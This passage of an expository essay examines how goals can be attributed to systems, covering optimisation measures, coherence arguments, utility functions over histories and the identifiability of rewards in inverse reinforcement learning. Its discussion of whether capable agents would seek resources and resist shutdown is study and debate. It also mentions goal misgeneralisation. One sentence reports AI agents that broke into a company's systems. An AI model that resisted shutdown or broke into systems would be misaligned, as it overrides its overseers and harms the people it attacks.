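The commenter who described an optimiser that always scores at least 100 bits objected to using tail probabilities, which measure how often chance would do *at least* as well as the system did. The commenter wanted to use the likelihood ratio instead, which compares the probability of the exact outcome with and without an optimiser.

This is a sound objection to treating the score as evidence by itself, and deducting the complexity of the ordering doesn't answer it. The message-length test does better because the sender must state the system's power as well as its goal. A claim that the system always scores at least 100 bits gives zero probability to a score of 10, so a message based on that claim cannot report that score. An ideal message takes log₂ (1/p) bits to report an event of probability p, so comparing the lengths of two messages is equivalent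 to comparing the likelihoods of the two hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

The commenter allowed that the original measure seemed to work if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose an optimiser is equally likely to score in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100, and the system scores between 10 and 11. In a large state space without ties, the probability of landing in that interval by chance is 1/2,048, which corresponds to 11 bits. With the optimiser it is 1/100. The result is therefore about 20 times more probable with the optimiser than without it, which is 4.4 bits of evidence. The other 6.6 bits are log₂ 100, the information needed to state how powerful the optimiser was. Even when the goal is known in advance, uncertainty about the system's power removes more than half of the apparent evidence.

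### Entropy as a goal

A short description can also be too easy to satisfy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, so almost everything seems to pursue the goal "increase entropy", including a cooling cup of tea. Flint raised this difficulty while considering whether orderings could replace his target sets. Thermodynamics would make the description correct for every physical system, and because the description is short, penalising complexity would not exclude it.

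Flint himself suggested looking at how flat such a ranking is. The vast majority of arrangements have high entropy, so nearly all of them rank close to the top. Yudkowsky's measure in bits already reflects this. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, and more even splits rank higher. The gas starts entirely on the left and spreads out until the split is 55 to 45. About 73% of all arrangements are at least that even, so the final state scores less than half a bit. Even an exact 50–50 split scores only 3.7 bits. Stating the goal "increase entropy" therefore adds more bits to a description of the outcome than it saves. If a pump then forces every molecule back to the left, the result scores 100 bits on an ordering by the number of molecules on the left.

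That reply depends on a prior in which every arrangement of the gas is equally likely. An observer who expected the gas to stay where it was would give its spreading a high score. Including ordinary physics in the prior would avoid this, but ordinary physics includes gravity, so a ball rolling into a bowl would lose its score too. Altair accepts this kind of relativity in *Draft*. In his example, space probes land on a cloudy planet and keep rolling together at the bottoms of craters. Anyone who knows about the craters would expect this, so the probes' movement counts as optimisation only by comparison with other landscapes they might have landed on.

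The second law also limits where an observer can find optimisation. Daniel C, in an essay on algorithmic thermodynamics, explains that the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so different starting states of an isolated system can't all end in the same state. An optimiser can bring only part of the system into a narrow range of states, and to do so it has to release waste heat, store information about the earlier disorder in its own memory, or use information it already had about that part. Altair notes in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, but a freezer has to warm the kitchen to make one.

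Someone therefore has to decide which part of the system matters. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that either saves or destroys the world, depending on its position. If the position is unknown, forcing the switch into the right one removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. One of his readers asked whether another mind might see the same event as a photon maximiser accidentally hitting a switch.

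A single flick gives little reason to prefer either description. The switch had an even chance of being in the right position anyway, so the goal of saving the world gains one bit of evidence, which is less than the number of bits needed to state that goal. If 100 such switches were all in the right position, the goal would gain 100 bits, while "emit photons" would gain almost nothing, because anyone who knows that warm bodies give off heat would have expected the photons.

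## Utility functions over histories and the coherence arguments

An observer can fit a utility function to an agent after the fact as easily as an ordering to a trajectory. Many writers on AI risk nevertheless hoped to use mathematics to rule out the cases where such a fit is uninformative. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, because any other agent would give up things it wanted and get nothing in return. These *coherence arguments* seemed to show that a very capable AI system would have goals of some kind.

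### What the theorem and the money pump establish

The theorem that these writers cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, such as an even chance of an apple or a banana. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
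- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility under some fixed utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes this as a compact way to write down choices. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to determine every choice, and the theorem allows those numbers to take any values.

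Money-pump arguments try to show why an agent should meet such conditions. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with an apple and ten cents. It pays a trader one cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The agent now has an apple and seven cents, when it could have kept its apple and all ten cents. It has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy would never have done worse and would sometimes have done better.

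*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) gives a version of the argument with cities, in which someone with circular preferences wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument doesn't determine which city to prefer. Three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and someone who follows any one of these rankings won't pay for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

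*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that none of the theorems usually cited states that an agent must maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses. The essay also argues that money pumps for transitivity assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might not rank a banana against an apple, even when the apple comes with the loss of a cent. It could then swap an apple for a banana, and the banana for an apple and one cent less. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. Its choices then depend on its past as well as on what it holds now.

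### Shah's construction

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) disputes an argument he had often heard. It was roughly that a superintelligent system will be rational, so it will satisfy the axioms, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever it wants. Shah replied that every possible system, including harmless ones, maximises expected utility, so the fact that a system does this can't support the conclusion that it will gather resources and resist being switched off.

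His construction starts from an agent's policy, which gives an action for every history. Call the policy π. The utility of taking action a after history h is

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a history is the sum of these values. Each step adds at most 1, so no policy can total more than T over T steps. The policy π gets 1 at every step, however the environment responds, so its total is always T. Any policy with a chance of departing from π has a lower expected total. Therefore π maximises expected utility, and the proof assumes nothing about how π behaves.

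Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose its program makes it twitch left, right, right and left. The function gives that sequence 4 out of 4, and a robot that did something useful instead at the second step would get at most 3. Shah stresses that this robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. A capable robot with that aim might guard its power supply to keep twitching, which could make it dangerous, but the robot in the example doesn't do this. If it breaks down after the fourth twitch, an observer can say that it assigned the highest utility to breaking down at that moment.

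This version has a flaw when a run can end early, as a co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out. Suppose π switches the robot off at the third of ten steps. Following π earns 3. A robot that leaves itself on loses one point at the third step but can then follow π for the other seven, earning 9. Giving zero utility to every step after the first departure from π fixes this by reducing that robot's total to 2. Shah had assumed runs that never end, where the problem doesn't arise.

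A policy that chooses at random still maximises expected utility, but the function no longer singles it out. If the robot flips a fair coin to decide between left and right, the function has to give both actions a utility of 1, so a robot that always twitches left does equally well. One of Shah's commenters had earlier called such constructions the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who paints the target round the bullet hole.

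### What the utility function ranges over

The theorem allows any set of outcomes, and the choice decides how much behaviour it can exclude. The fruit trader shows this most easily.

| What the trader's utility depends on | Can a utility function fit the circular trade? |
|---|---|
| The fruit it holds | Only if it values all three fruits equally |
| The fruit and the money it holds | Only if an apple and seven cents is at least as good as an apple and ten cents |
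| The whole history of trades | Always |

In the first row the trades form a loop, so no utility function fits a trader who strictly prefers each new fruit. In the second row the trader has less money after each trade and never returns to the same state, so a function can fit the trades, but only if the trader doesn't mind losing money. Most people would call the trades irrational because they assume the trader does mind. In the third row, the trader may value a history in which it swapped an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for another apple, paying a cent each time.

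*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result that generalises the first row. It assumes that each action leads to a definite next state and that only the final state has value. Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only if the agent is indifferent between all states. For example, suppose the agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. Staying in x0 is optimal only if no other state is better. The same holds for every other state, so all the states must be equally good. The result depends on the agent's choices from every state, so an observer who saw it stay in x0 for one run could conclude only that x0 was at least as good as the rest.

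Whether utility is defined over states or histories also affects what an observer should expect from an agent whose utility function is unknown. Suppose an agent makes two moves. If it first turns left, it enters a dead end and stays there whichever of three second moves it makes. If it first turns right, the three second moves lead to three different rooms. If the four final states have independent random values, the best one lies to the right with probability 3/4. If the random values are instead assigned to the six histories, three on each side, the probability is 1/2. Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking are related to the first calculation. They show that for most reward functions drawn at random over states, far-sighted optimal agents tend to keep more final states within reach. This tendency disappears with random utilities over histories.

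Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues that restricting utility functions to states excludes ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether this happened, since records can be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be content to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. Many moral rules concern how someone acts as well as how things end up.

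Ngo also doubts that defining utility over states rules out much behaviour in practice. A traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back looks incoherent, but comes home slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. Strictly speaking, the traveller has never chosen twice between the same options. Any behaviour is also optimal for an agent that values all states equally. And a short record of behaviour can always be reconciled with some strange belief, such as the fruit trader believing that three swaps would win a prize.

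People usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, their friends say they changed their mind, not that an ice cream after a refusal is a different product. Philosophers of decision theory call splitting outcomes this finely *fine individuation*, and know that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. One proposed solution is to ask people whether they were distinguishing the outcomes. This works only if they can answer truthfully, and using it means accepting that their choices alone don't show whether they were.

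A commenter on Ngo's argument tried to repair the domain by counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimising process likely to exist would favour one over the other. Two random sequences of twitches would then count as one outcome, so no utility function could rank the one the robot happened to perform above the other. This removes the trivial function, but it requires knowing which differences matter to optimising processes. Ngo replied that anyone who already has empirical grounds for expecting some goals and not others gains little by adding a coherence theorem.

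### Whether the arguments assume a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, accepted Shah's construction but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim it refutes. On her reading, the arguments' conclusion is that expected utility is the right way to model an agent already assumed to be goal-directed. The early literature partly supports her. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish, and only then argues that it will come to have a utility function.

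Shah replied that readers had taken the stronger claim from such works, whether or not the works made it. Kosoy's reading starts from the assumption that a system has goals, so an observer can't use it to find out *whether* the system has them. She thought that knowing that goal-directed agents maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints. She therefore wanted to look for better mathematical assumptions about goal-directed behaviour, whereas Ngo preferred to give up on formal coherence as a predictor.

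Ronny Fernandez proposed one such constraint in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). Fernandez agrees that every object maximises some utility function, but calls a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. The best way can be the one that takes a particular observer the least effort, as when someone predicts a chess program by asking what move would help it win instead of working through its code. It can also be the one that takes the shortest program. A program that predicts the twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly. One that models the world, works out the consequences of each action and then selects the twitch will be longer and no more accurate.

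This is close to Yudkowsky's message-length test, and it handles Shah's function the same way, because writing down the function requires describing the whole policy. It also depends on the choice of language. Description lengths in two languages can differ by a constant, which may be far larger than the length of a program for a twitching robot.

Shah objected that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This counts against the first meaning of "best", which depends on what the observer knows. It is a weaker objection to the second, because a description of the laptop's software might predict its behaviour more briefly than any account of its goals. But an observer who can't find the shortest program has to use the best model available.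 Another commenter added that an engineer would have to work out much of a proposed AI system's behaviour to apply the test, and could then check directly whether the system deceived people, without asking whether it was goal-directed.

### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objects to the form of Shah's argument. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she points out that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. A creature that twitches may have preferences that its twitching doesn't serve. If it can notice this and change itself, it will, even though an outside observer could have fitted a utility function to its twitching.

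Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 for morning classes, then saves $1 by switching to evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer could suppose the assistant likes talking to salespeople. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

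Grace describes three ways such pressure could work: the agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent competitors may displace it. She expects reform to leave an agent close to where it started. If it has been trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards whatever it wants. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no such pressure to reform itself, but its owner, who wouldn't trade thirteen on any day, may still want to change it.

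Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still choose inconsistently between certain gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system with nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all. In reply, Ngo pressed her on whether a system has preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the difference between preferences and behaviour with two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, and the couple in the other can't agree on where to go. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. The example works because anyone can look through the window and see two people. Ngo notes that when Grace tries to say what counts as a preference inside an agent, she falls back on its tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again behaviour.

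Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Designers could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but nobody can find health points in a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. On this analogy, a utility function may summarise an agent's choices well, but it does not describe the mechanism that produces them.

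Shah replied that he accepted the argument if it began with an agent that cared about something reasonably simple. He objected to inferring from intelligence alone that an agent cares about anything, and he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be said to care. Grace then distinguished *weakly* having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) from *strongly* having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). On this account, coherence might move an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, but a separate argument has to show that the agent weakly has goals to begin with. Shah agreed, though neither of them knew how strong the effect would be. AI Impacts later published a summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved and which states that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour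 and doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

### The exchange of 2026

In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that Shah's objection missed how the original argument worked. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning gets rewards for its results, and strategies that go round in circles get less reward. Training would therefore "crush out" arbitrary preferences over histories, including a preference for circular trades. His example was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

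Another commenter replied that the argument has two steps. The first is to show that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is to infer from this that a highly competent agent will seek resources and resist interference. Training on results is a good argument for the first step, and the commenter expected powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that argument relies on a premise about how developers train AI systems, which doesn't follow from the coherence theorems.

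The reply is right about the logic, and the fruit trader shows what the extra premise adds. If training rewards the trader for the money it has left, circular trades cost it three cents a lap and will tend to disappear. The remaining policy still maximises a function of the kind Shah described, because every policy does. But the observer now also knows what the training rewarded, and so has a reason to prefer a utility function that depends on money. That reason covers only the situations that arose in training. If nobody offered trades on Sundays during training, a trader that would go in circles on Sundays would have earned just as much. The reward that shaped an agent also isn't necessarily what the agent values, so inferring a reward function from behaviour is a separate problem.

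Part of the disagreement was over what "coherence arguments" means. A third participant complained that critics kept defining the term narrowly enough to make the arguments easy to refute, and said it had always covered a wide class that included Yudkowsky's comment. The second commenter disagreed, and used the term only for the claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. Under that definition, the prediction that developers will keep training such agents is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

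The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They all want the share prices to show their favourite silly numbers, and none of them cares about finishing with the most pretend money. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to anyone who followed a coherent procedure. That would happen only if at least one pupil wanted the money, or traded as though they did. Running out of money would remove the other pupils from the market but wouldn't change what they had wanted, so a pupil who had made a share price show 666 for a minute would have no reason to regret it.

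## Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, or policy, in a given environment. The agent can be a person, an animal or an AI system. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with the environment and a reward function, and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces similar questions back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a controller's costs from its optimal policy. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, modelling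 how humans and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a reward function for a task. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. Anyone writing a reward function for driving by hand would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, so it may be easier to record people driving and infer the function.

Copying the driver's policy would be simpler still, but a copy is only reliable in situations like those in the recordings. The right reward function would also predict what the driver would do on an unfamiliar road. Cao et al. compare this with Robert Lucas's criticism of economic models, that people change how they make decisions when a government changes its policy. To predict behaviour in new conditions, we need the agent's actual reward, but many other rewards may fit what it has done so far.

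### Rewards that fit the same policy

A *planner* is a procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Ng and Russell assumed a perfectly rational planner. Their agent always follows a policy with the highest expected total reward, after discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

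Even with a rational planner, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because an agent that has nothing to gain or lose can't make a mistake. Ng and Russell worked out which other rewards fit. In every state, the observed action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition for each alternative action a is

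(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can search their solutions efficiently, but a reward of zero in every state always satisfies them.

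Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives, and preferring rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a definite answer and avoids a reward that is zero everywhere. However, the agent's behaviour doesn't support the choice, since an agent may only slightly prefer what it does to the alternatives.

There are also families of non-zero rewards whose members an observer can't tell apart. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described *potential shaping*. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

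Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. Suppose also that A has a potential of 5 and B has a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
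| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

"Go to B and stay" is the best policy under both rewards, as the discounted totals show, even though the shaped reward seems to describe an agent that likes A. Under the shaped reward, moving to A gives 4.5, the largest reward in the table, while moving to B gives a reward of −4.

| Path | Original total | Shaped total |
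|---|---|---|
| Start in A and stay | 0 | −5 |
| Start in A, go to B and stay | 10 | 5 |
| Start in B and stay | 10 | 10 |
| Start in B, go to A and stay | 0 | 0 |

The potential adds 4.5 to an agent's reward when it arrives in A and subtracts 5 on its next step, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. These changes cancel all along the path, except that an agent starting in A loses 5 without having received the earlier bonus. Every path from A loses the same amount, and the agent can't choose where it starts, so the loss doesn't affect which path is best.

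Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to be safe when nothing more is known about the environment. But many other changes are harmless in a particular environment. In the original example, the agent would still do best to stay in B if it earned 0.5 for moving from B to A.

### What further observations can settle

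More observations help if they come from conditions in which the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. In the example, the two rewards lead to different policies when the discount is 0.5. An agent with the original reward still goes to B and stays there. An agent with the shaped reward goes to A and stays there, because the penalty after moving to A now counts for much less. Starting from B, going to A and staying there is now worth 4, while staying in B is worth only 2.

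Changing how actions lead to new states may also help, depending on what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose A and B are rooms with a red button that keeps the agent where it is and a green one that moves it to the other room. An experimenter then swaps what the buttons do. If the rewards are for moves between rooms, as in the table, both agents press the other button and end up in B as before. No rewiring can make them behave differently, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. If the rewards are instead for pressing a particular button in a particular room, the agent with the original reward now settles in A, where it earns 1 for each press of the green button. The agent with the shaped reward settles in B, where each press of the green button earns 4.5.

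Cao and colleagues proved a general result about rewards that depend on the state and the action, for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. Such agents take every action sometimes and better actions more often. Their behaviour reveals more than a perfect maximiser's, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Zero reward also no longer fits every policy, since it would make the agent choose all actions equally often.

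A single policy still isn't enough to identify the reward. For any numbers v(s) assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of being in each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of then reaching s′, and λ is the size of the bonus for variety. The terms in v are a form of potential shaping. The two-room example has four unknown rewards, one for each button in each room. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, the probability of pressing red in each room, so two values remain free.

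A second policy can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues showed that if two agents share a reward but have different discounts, or face sufficiently different environments, their policies typically determine the reward up to an added constant. Discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 would be enough in the two-room example. Discounts of 0.9 and 0.89 would also work in theory, but small errors in the observed frequencies would then cause large errors in the inferred reward. The observer must also know each agent's discount and have good reason to think the agents share a reward.

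A deadline can provide similar variation. If an agent has a fixed number of steps left and its reward doesn't change over time, it gives less weight to the future as the end approaches. Under certain conditions on the environment, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from how the agent's policy changes.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the case where the agent always acts optimally and the experimenter chooses the environments. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. This assumption excludes the shaped reward in the A and B example, because arriving in A earns −0.5 or 4.5 depending on where the agent came from.

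In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish between these explanations. In one version, the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If its discount factor is 0.9 per step, seven extra steps reduce the value of x by about half, so the reward at y must be at least about half as large as the reward at x. A trained agent can likewise pursue something that merely coincided with its reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

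An experimenter who can build any environment needs very few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first divides the states into pairs and has the agent choose one from each, repeating this with the winners until one best state remains. A similar search finds the worst state. For each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice. This measures rewards much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries measure utilities. Because each experiment can test many states at once, ten experiments are enough to find the best of 1,024 states, about ten more find the worst, and seven then place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

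Nobody can rearrange the real world so freely, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They learned much more about the rewards from a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

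Every experiment of this kind leaves some ambiguity. The zero point and units of the rewards remain arbitrary, as with utilities. A constant reward also still fits the behaviour, so the method has to assume that the agent isn't completely indifferent.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer doesn't always need to find the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity that a source of data leaves with the ambiguity that a task can tolerate. A source is good enough for a task if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that task. In the A and B example, either reward works for getting a robot to do well in the same two states with the same discount, but the choice between them matters for predicting a less patient agent.

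Different kinds of data also leave different ambiguities. Suppose an agent could tell the observer which of two paths it preferred, even if the paths started in different places. One path starts in A, goes to B and stays. The other starts in B, visits A once, then returns to B and stays. The first path has the higher total under the original reward (10 against 9), but the second has the higher total under the shaped reward (9 against 5). A single answer would therefore rule out one of the two rewards, which no amount of watching optimal behaviour at a discount of 0.9 could do.

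Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity in environments that involve chance. Suppose a lever delivers food half the time. A reward of 1 for each pull, whether or not it delivers food, has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for pulls that deliver food and 0 for the rest. Both lead to the same behaviour with this lever, but not with one that always delivers food. Behaviour places no constraint on rewards for events that can't happen in the environment, such as the agent walking through a wall.

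Research in 2025 and 2026 has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them from finite sets of states to more general spaces, including continuous ones. It shows that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity affects every method, since no analysis of the data can distinguish two rewards that produce identical data.

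Researchers often get a unique answer by adding a convention, such as setting the reward for one chosen action to zero in every state. If the reward for staying put is set to zero in the A and B example, the only equivalent reward function on the original scale gives 10 for moving from A to B and −10 for moving back. It predicts the right behaviour at a discount of 0.9, but someone who took it literally would conclude that the agent cares about moving and gets nothing from being in B.

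A more modest aim is to learn a reward that works in a new environment, even if the observer hasn't fully identified it. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee this. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a similar approach to games, where the learned reward should preserve how a player responds to an opponent. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

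### When the planner is unknown

All these results depend on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions, and nobody knows this for humans. Suppose that every evening a man sets his alarm for six, and every morning he switches it off and sleeps until eight. Most people would say that he wants to get up early but is too sleepy. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* treats an explanation like this as a pair of a planner and a reward. A pair fits if applying the planner to the reward gives the observed policy, and many pairs fit this man's behaviour.

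| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well in the evening but gives in to sleepiness in the morning | Getting up early is good |
| Is fully rational | Switching off an alarm and going back to sleep is good |
| Follows the man's actual policy, whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the man does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the man does, 0 for anything else |
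| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as in the top row | Getting up early is bad |

The pairs that use the fixed policy, the highest immediate reward or the lowest immediate reward are *degenerate*, because anyone can construct them for any policy without learning what the agent wants. The reward of 1 for whatever the man does is the function Shah used for the twitching robot.

If the planner can be anything, any reward function will fit the man's behaviour. This ambiguity is much worse than that from potential shaping, and watching him in more environments doesn't necessarily reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what he would do in every possible state, so more watching would add nothing. Amin and Singh's experiments work because their agent is optimal in every environment. A planner that can be irrational in different ways in different environments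 could fit any result.

This could have serious consequences for a machine that tried to help the man. Armstrong and Mindermann measure *regret*, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. They cite a proof that every policy the machine might follow has, for some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret. Without assumptions about the planner, the machine can't rule out that this function is the man's.

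### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so it would be natural to reject them with a penalty on description length, as Altair does with retrofitted orderings. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, with complexity again meaning Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has two steps:

1. Take any pair that fits the policy. Applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than any pair that fits it.
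2. A program for the policy also needs only a short addition to specify a degenerate pair. For instance, the addition could say "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and set the reward to zero.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs in a pair, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, also adds only a few bits, so simplicity can't show whether the man thinks getting up early is good or bad.

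A complexity penalty works against retrofitted orderings because the alternative explanation, chance, doesn't need to specify an ordering. Here all the competing pairs reproduce the man's entire policy, so each must contain enough information to specify it. This is true even if the shortest program for his behaviour weighs a wish to get up early against sleepiness, because a degenerate pair can contain that program and use it as a black box.

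The proof relies on what the paper calls a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can carry out the operations that build the degenerate pairs. Ordinary languages meet this condition because the operations are simple, such as reversing a sign or finding the action with the highest reward. As with any result about description length, someone could still design a language specifically to make the intended pair shortest.

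Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's irrationality has to specify the size of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people, and within the same person over time. An explanation that most people would accept may therefore contain a lot of information beyond the policy itself.

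If the conjecture is right and the intended pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate pair, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Further observations can't reduce that factor, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. An observer who considers a reward and its exact opposite equally likely has no more reason to help the man get up than to let him sleep.

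Other ways of measuring simplicity don't solve the problem. Penalising long running times doesn't exclude the planner that just follows the policy, since it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring a simple reward allows the pair in which every outcome has the same reward, and requiring a simple planner allows the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all the degenerate pairs in the table, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair for some states and another for the rest.

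### Adding assumptions about the agent

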